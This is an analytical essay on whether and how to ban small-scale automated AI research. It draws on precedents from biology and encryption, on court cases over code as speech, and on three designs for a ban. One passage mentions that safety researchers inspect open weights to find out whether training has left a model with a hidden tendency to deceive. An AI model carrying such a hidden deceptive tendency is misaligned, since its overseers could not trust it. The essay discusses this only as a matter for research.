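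CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes, revived the questions of the 1970s. Scientists again published a call for restraint, this time against changing embryos in ways that children would inherit, and then held a large international conference. Many countries already had laws or guidelines against creating a pregnancy from an edited embryo, and almost all scientists complied.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. He had used a forged ethics approval to recruit couples. His university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. Two colleagues received lesser sentences.

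Perhaps more than 99.9 percent of scientists obeyed the rule against creating gene-edited babies, but it still failed to prevent the births. Authorities acted only after the first babies had been born, and He Jiankui was easy to identify because he planned to announce his work. A scientist who wanted the result more than the fame could have stayed hidden for longer, though the clinic, the parents and his colleagues would all have had to keep the secret.

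The damage from the gene-edited baby experiment stayed small because anyone who wanted to repeat it would have needed embryos, an IVF clinic and willing parents, and would have faced the same risk of prison. A single person who defies a ban on AI research could release a method that thousands of people copy within days. The same rate of defiance could therefore do much more harm in AI than in medicine.

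### Gain-of-function research and public money

Gain-of-function research changes what a virus or other microbe can do, such as making it spread more easily or infect new hosts. The results can help scientists design vaccines and predict how diseases will evolve, but an accident could start a pandemic. In January 2012, influenza researchers voluntarily paused some of this work on bird flu. They planned to stop for 60 days but did not resume for about a year. From 2014 to 2017, the US government withheld funding for several kinds of gain-of-function experiment.

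In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous projects and write stricter rules. The deadlines passed without a new policy, as Reason (2025) reported that September, and NIH appeared to still be funding risky virology. The policy was released in July 2026. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first "explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research.

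The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding work that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a microbe spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and bringing back an extinct one. Stopping privately funded work completely would take a new law.

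The policy still gives universities strong reasons to watch their staff. Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal involves such work, and a university official must certify the application. Each year, a review panel may audit up to 25 percent of the statements that deny such work. Violators can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years, and the government may treat one researcher's violation as the university's own. Universities that receive federal money must also report dangerous projects that someone else pays for.

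Controls on buying some physical materials provide another check. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* describes a separate rule that NIH announced in November 2026. From July 2027, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the government's screening rules, and from October they must do the same when buying machines that make it.

Even with these advantages, the boundary is hard to draw. In 2022, NIH rebuked Boston University for not asking permission before an experiment with an altered Covid virus, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). The altered virus was less lethal to mice than the original, though headlines described a deadly new strain. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who wants stricter controls, as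 saying that agencies could apply the new policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps prevent and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that agencies already suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, and that the projects remain suspended until the agencies finish writing detailed guidance. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

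### Where AI research fits

The table compares the four cases with automated AI research by small actors.

| Research | What a violator needs | Main pressure to comply | Known defiance | Ease of copying a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A laboratory and biological materials | Colleagues' opinion | None in open research | Low |
| Encryption exports, until 2000 | A computer | Criminal law | Open and repeated | Very high |
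| Edited babies | Embryos, a clinic and willing parents | Law and professional standing | He and his team | Low |
| Gain-of-function research | Microbes and a secure laboratory | Public funding | Disputes over which work needs permission | Low to moderate |
| Small-scale automated AI research | A chip and a downloaded model | None yet | No ban to defy | Very high for code and methods |

Among past restrictions on research, those on encryption are the closest match, and the comparison suggests that a ban would be hard to enforce. In both cases a person can do the work at home, and others can easily copy the result. Businesses would also want to use research agents, as they wanted encryption, and would press for exceptions.

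But the comparison with encryption is too pessimistic in one respect, because someone who downloads a better training method still needs enough chips to train a powerful model, whereas Zimmermann's program gave its users strong encryption immediately. A ban that failed to contain ideas could therefore still slow the building of dangerous systems, for as long as building them required large clusters and governments controlled those clusters.

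Researchers' attitudes also matter. Berg and his colleagues asked other biologists to join a pause, and most of the field accepted the reasons, though some resented the request. AI researchers are more divided. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the government to help pace automated research, but Jeremy Howard and others think opening this research to everyone is safer. If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that some people in the industry proudly declare that humanity should die at the hands of AIs and might continue regardless of what others think. Social pressure would have little effect on them, and their number is unknown.

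### Pressure from funders, universities and publishers

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. The gain-of-function policy is a model for doing this without police. A public funder could require professors to state that they will not let agents search for better ways to train general-purpose models, and then audit a sample of these statements. If it audited a quarter of them each year, a professor who signed one every year would have a 68 percent chance of being audited at least once in four years.

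An auditor might not recognise forbidden research in a folder of training programs, and a professor could keep some work out of the records. But losing public funding for five years would end many academic careers, and few professors would risk that for an 11 percent improvement in training speed.

Universities could do more of the checking because they run the machines. The agent in Dublin submitted its experiments one at a time to a shared cluster, so the cluster's records would have shown a long series of similar runs. The records could not prove that an agent was in charge, but an administrator could ask the researchers about the runs. The administrator would have a strong reason to ask if one group's violation could cost the whole university its grants.

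Journals and conferences have less power to stop research from spreading than they once did. A biologist in 1974 needed a journal to reach other scientists, but AI researchers commonly post their papers and code online before a journal or conference accepts them. A conference that refused the work would deny the researchers credit but would not keep the method from readers. To block access, governments would have to involve the sites that host papers and code, and users could still send copies to one another.

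Even dangerous biology research can be hard to keep out of print. In 2011 an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave important details out of two papers on bird flu that could spread between ferrets. The board changed its advice a few months later, and both journals published the work in full. The 2026 policy only recommends that editors consider stricter review.

Credit matters to many small actors outside universities, though. People who release useful AI software usually do it under their own names, as Karpathy did with *autoresearch*, and the credit helps them find jobs, customers or investors. Under a ban, it would be evidence against them. A ban would probably discourage many of the most capable people, who have good careers to lose, and leave more of the illegal work to anonymous users. Investors and customers could put similar pressure on a start-up, and the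 organisers of an online collective, unlike its anonymous contributors, usually have public reputations to protect.

None of this pressure reaches a hobbyist who pays for the hardware, doesn't want credit and tells nobody. Funders can still affect hobbyists indirectly, because hobbyists build on methods and software that academics publish and would have less to start from if professors stopped publishing new training methods. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that those who defied the ban would get nothing close to the funding academics get now. That would hurt a project that needs 64 chips for a year much more than one that costs $50 a night.

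The gain-of-function policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even the use of software to design new microbes, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns. A similar policy for AI would have to regulate the computational work that this one deliberately excludes, and officials could not enforce it through controls on laboratories, microbes and DNA suppliers.

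Universities would probably also be overcautious. A university that could lose all its grants has little to gain by defending a borderline project, and researchers who follow rules carefully would be the most likely to stop their work. They could include a group that uses an agent to measure whether AI self-improvement is speeding up. The group's results would help governments decide whether the ban was necessary, but a nervous administrator might notice only that the agent improves models and tell the group to stop.

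## Free expression, academic freedom and concentration of power

If a university stops a harmless project out of caution, the researchers can only complain to the university, but if a government orders them to stop, they can go to court. Their chances of winning would depend on whether the government was restricting running an experiment, publishing a method, or releasing code or model weights.

A hobbyist who leaves an agent running overnight is conducting an experiment. If the agent finds a better way to train models, the hobbyist can describe it in a blog post and release the program and the finished model for others to download. American courts would probably give the government the most freedom to restrict the experiment and the least to restrict the blog post. This is a problem for the ban's supporters, because a small actor's discovery matters most when someone with far more chips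 reads about it.

### Four American cases

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. Examples include a court order blocking a magazine article and a rule that scientists need a licence before they publish.

Daniel Bernstein faced such a rule as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it, along with the source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed an export licence for both, and dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges ruled for him. They found that cryptographers use source code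 to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. They held the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, could delay decisions indefinitely and did not have to defend them in court.

The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. They did not hold that all software is speech, and they left open whether a licensing scheme with clear criteria and deadlines would survive. The dissenting judge thought that most people want encryption code for what it does, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech. That September the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government announced looser rules before the rehearing, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Later courts can use the withdrawn opinion's reasoning but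 do not have to follow it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code but said the electronic version could need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit unanimously held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

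Junger's victory was partial, because a court can still weigh what the code does against the value of sharing it. The judges said national security can justify restrictions, but the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule would directly reduce it. They did not decide whether the encryption rules met that standard, and sent the case back to the lower court because the government had just changed the rules. Their ruling on source code still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

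The government did win a case about publishing dangerous knowledge, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department asked the magazine to remove the technical details. The magazine refused, and the government sued. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin forbade publication of those details. He accepted that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get one sooner. He also relied on a "disparity of risk", because wrongly allowing the article could lead to nuclear war, while wrongly stopping it was a mistake someone could correct later.

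No higher court ruled on that decision. Other newspapers published the information, the government dropped its case, and the magazine ran the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

The most recent of the four cases concerns files for making guns on a 3D printer. New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, and the company Defense Distributed challenged the law. The Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because it had not explained what, if anything, its files expressed. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether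 code that communicates something is protected "without more". *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reported in September that the Court had told New Jersey to respond. Until the Supreme Court rules, whether a researcher's code is protected may depend on where in the country the researcher lives.

### Experiments, methods and weights

None of the four courts had to decide whether running a program is speech. A limit on the number of chips or the size of a training run applies to everyone, whatever they want to say. It resembles building permits, which the Ninth Circuit said carry little danger of censorship. A ban defined by purpose is more open to challenge, because whether it applies depends on what the researcher is trying to find out.

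An agent can rewrite a training program a hundred times in one night without anyone reading the results. Bernstein and Junger succeeded because programmers read one another's source code, an argument that hardly applies to code no person has read, though it does apply to the final version if the hobbyist posts it with an explanation for other people to study. Karpathy's *autoresearch*, with its short program and plain-text instructions, would probably count as expressive even under the Third Circuit's stricter test.

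A ban on publishing methods would be the hardest to defend in court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) studied how the government might classify AI research, as it does nuclear weapons research. They concluded that enforcing such a scheme would be a prior restraint of the most suspect kind, legal only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They found no clear precedent for treating a speculative risk, even of human extinction, as sufficient. Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, so at least one of them wants such restrictions to work. A treaty would not avoid the problem, because American courts put constitutional rights above treaties.

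The Wisconsin judge's reasoning gives the ban some support. A hobbyist cannot build superintelligence in a basement either, but a published method could save a large developer from dead ends. The judge had stronger evidence of the danger, though, because hydrogen bombs already existed and everyone knew what they could do. The 11 percent speed-up that Karpathy's agent found would fall far short of the legal standard. A discovery like the Transformer might meet it, but officials would have to recognise its importance before publication. That could be hard, since the Transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation.

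Congress could instead punish people after they publish. That would avoid the rule against prior restraints, but a law that singles out one subject usually faces strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. They think a court could accept future harms from AI in the same way, and would find biological weapons more convincing than loss of control. But the 2010 ruling concerned help given directly to named groups, which is quite different from posting a paper for everyone to read.

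Model weights probably have the least protection of anything a researcher might publish. Mark and Scher argue that people do not discuss a model's billions of numbers one by one, and they compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs. They write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, but the code in that case, Snuffle, was source code, so the court did not need to rule on object code. The Third Circuit's test better supports their conclusion. A professor could still answer that scientists study weights and release them with papers so that others can check the results.

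The government could therefore require a licence to release powerful models. Mark and Scher think courts would accept one if the law set clear standards, officials decided quickly, applicants could appeal to a judge and the government had to justify each refusal. MIRI's draft treaty would have trouble meeting these conditions if American officials applied it as written, since the treaty's officials can move the boundary of forbidden research and lower a compute limit overnight. A licensing law for weights would at least target the few companies that train strong open-weight models, and those companies are also the easiest to find.

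### Export rules and European law

American export controls currently favour publication. A company may need a licence to send an unpublished training method to one foreign customer, but a hobbyist can publish the same method online without one. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is outside the main export regulations once someone makes it publicly available without restriction, including on the internet. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* explains that this exempts most open-source software. The exclusion also covers manuscripts that researchers send to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers, if they intend to publish them.

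The government has made exceptions that keep some published encryption software under the regulations, along with files posted online that are ready to feed into a machine to make a gun. Officials could write a similar exception for model weights or for research-agent software that is ready to run. Extending one to a written description of a method would be harder, because of the First Amendment and because the gun exception depends on the file being ready for use.

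The European Union protects research more explicitly. Article 13 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and requires respect for academic freedom. Article 52 allows limits on these rights if they are set out in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and are necessary and proportionate to a genuine public interest. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. A European ban on training runs above a certain size could probably be defended as proportionate. A ban that stopped a professor from studying a whole subject on a few chips would be much harder to justify, especially if a narrower rule on large developers would achieve most of the benefit.

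### What a broad ban would cost

An unclear rule can do damage before courts strike it down. Bernstein exchanged letters with officials for a long time without learning what he was allowed to publish, and the Ninth Circuit found evidence that other cryptographers had begun to censor themselves. Junger worried that he might not be able to admit foreign students to his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. A worldwide ban on teaching forbidden methods would create the same problem for a course on training language models, and excluding foreign students would not solve it.

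Many students will soon expect an agent to help with their training experiments. A lecturer could limit exercises to old methods on an approved list. But a student who finds an improvement during one would have to keep it out of the coursework or report it to the government.

Other scientists also need code and weights to check published results. If a study relies on a closed model, the company can change or withdraw that model before anyone repeats the work. When access to Claude Fable 5 stopped three days after its release, researchers who had begun experiments with it had no copy to continue with. Someone who uses an open-weight model can keep the exact version for years and share it with critics.

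Another reason independent safety researchers depend on open weights is that they often need to read and alter a model's internal values to learn how it represents information, or whether training has given it a hidden tendency to deceive. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely allow this. They also publish less than they used to. IFP notes, for example, that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training recipe and data in detail in 2020.

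MIRI's draft would let people keep existing open-weight models and would allow some exceptions for safety tests, so outsiders' safety research on these models would not stop. It would become less valuable if large developers kept improving their private models while outsiders studied models from before the ban. If the ban also stopped the large developers, old models would stay useful for longer. A ban would therefore harm safety research most if it restricted releases but let the leading companies continue in private.

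Detecting small-scale research would also mean watching many people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose officials monitor the 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences, and 99.9 percent of them obey the ban. If the monitoring flags 90 percent of violators and 1 percent of everyone else, it will flag 63 of the 70 violators and 699 innocent people. Officials would have to question about 11 law-abiding researchers for each violator caught. These error rates are invented and probably optimistic, since an overnight search for better spam-filter settings can look much like forbidden research.

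Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They defend it because they expect the alternative to be much worse, and they hope to limit the damage to the field of AI. To someone who thinks superintelligence has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, almost any of these harms is worth accepting if the ban works. But the harms are certain, while the benefit of extending the ban to small actors depends on how much danger they add once the large developers have stopped.

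### Who would gain power

A ban that applies only to some people can also change who controls AI. This was part of Jeremy Howard's objection to Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Fable 5, in the thread that Willison reproduced. He argued that the company widened its advantage over everyone else by keeping its best model for its own frontier research and limiting its customers. His alternative was for a leading company that claims to want a slowdown to give up this use of its own model. Howard himself would rather open self-improvement to as many people as possible.

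He has a strong case against a restriction that the leading company designs and applies only to its customers. But if a rival used the model to take the lead, his rule would restrict the rival and free the former leader, and the two could keep overtaking each other indefinitely.

IFP also warns that if a company automates its research and keeps the results private, its internal models could become far more capable than any the public can use. The company might then gain great economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative but notes that companies have often used such imbalances to cause widespread harm.

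Opening up the research would spread knowledge much faster than it would spread chips. If every hobbyist published every discovery, OpenAI could apply them all with roughly 27,000 times the computing power of a start-up with 64 chips. Small actors would know as much as the leaders but still couldn't build the same systems. They would benefit considerably from being able to do more with the models they have, but anyone who wanted to misuse those models could also do more with them.

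The same imbalance exists between countries. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster capacity is in the United States and 15 percent is in China. Most other countries cannot train a leading model, so adapting an open-weight one is their main way to get AI suited to their own languages and institutions. MIRI's draft would initially give control of the treaty to the two countries with the most chips. Governments elsewhere might reasonably suspect that a ban on small-scale research would make their dependence permanent.

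Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse powers to centralise AI hardware, monitor training and track researchers. They argue that the current course is more dangerous, because the first company to build a superintelligence it could control might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. They propose to limit abuse through shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency.

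That reply is fairly strong against someone who wants no restrictions. It is weaker as a defence of monitoring small actors, because a ban on large developers alone would also stop those few people from getting a superintelligence, at least while building one took many chips. To justify tracking professors and hobbyists, MIRI has to show that their research would defeat the narrower ban. Its main evidence is the rate of algorithmic progress in years when the largest companies were doing much of the research.

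### If the work moved to small actors

An exemption for small actors could encourage large companies to move their research to them. A company barred from running research agents could pay a hundred start-ups to run them, each with 64 chips. At $3.49 an hour per chip, renting the 6,400 chips for a year would cost about $196 million. The chips would provide less than half a percent of the computing capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but for more than half of Barnett's 36 methods, each start-up could repeat the published experiments in less than a day per method. Employees could also leave to found exempt companies.

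Lawmakers could deal with the most obvious version by treating every group that a company owns, funds or directs as part of that company. The November chip rule already classifies a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary by its ultimate parent. A gift to a university with no formal conditions is harder to classify, and a professor who publishes voluntarily may have no link to any company. In those cases, the law would have to restrict how large developers use outside methods. MIRI, for example, proposes allowing only approved techniques in large training runs, which would give companies little reason to pay for discoveries they could not use.

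### Three designs compared

| Design | What it would reach | Main weakness | Cost to small actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on everyone | Large developers, universities and most start-ups, with hobbyists mainly deterred by fear of punishment | Secret work and anonymous publication | High: possible prison, monitoring, and limits on teaching and publishing |
| Ban on large developers only | The organisations best able to turn a discovery into a much stronger model | Small actors keep publishing, and work may move to them | Low: open-weight models may improve more slowly |
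| Ban on large developers, with light duties for the rest | The same organisations, with some warning when a smaller project grows | People who own their chips and do not report | Moderate: some paperwork and less privacy for cloud customers |

IFP supports none of these bans but suggests five tests for policies on automated research. A policy should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be cheap or useful even if the feared risks never appear. It should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

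A ban on everyone does badly on most of these tests. It would cover a great deal of harmless work, have large downsides even if automated research turned out to be safe, and require an agency with power over what scientists may study. It does better on the fourth test, because less careful people could not legally continue work that careful people had given up, though some might continue illegally.

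A ban on large developers alone is much cheaper and easier to defend in court, since it can be based on computing power instead of the content of research. If only one country adopted it, though, that country's companies would fall behind. IFP also worries that a frightening incident could push politicians into broad and poorly reasoned measures. Its example is a ban on new data centers, which would slow AI research but also take away computing power that people could use for other problems. A hurried ban on all automated AI research could similarly stop the hospital's tumour classifier along with the work that caused the alarm.

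The third design would add duties for suppliers and institutions that can carry them out. Cloud companies could check the identity of anyone who rents more than a few dozen chips, and tell the regulator when a customer's use grows quickly. A university or start-up with more chips than that could be required to state each year whether agents run most of its experiments. Anyone who found an unusually large improvement could report it confidentially, without having to ask permission to publish. A hobbyist with one graphics card would have no duties.

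Requirements of this kind would raise fewer constitutional problems than requiring a licence to do or publish research. Gomes would rather build safeguards into the chips themselves, but expects that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more research where auditors can see it. Cheap access to chips would give professors a reason to register. The subsidy would also help poorer universities, and it would help officials notice if small projects were becoming more capable than lawmakers had assumed.

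Light duties would not stop a determined person from publishing a dangerous method, and a ban on everyone would not stop one who stayed anonymous. The broader ban's advantage is that it would deter more people, including many who now publish openly. Someone who believes that one more discovery like the Transformer could make superintelligence possible on a few dozen chips may find that decisive. People who expect dangerous systems to need large clusters for at least another ten years have little reason to accept the ban's extra burdens now, and they could use the reports from the third design to check whether that expectation still holds.
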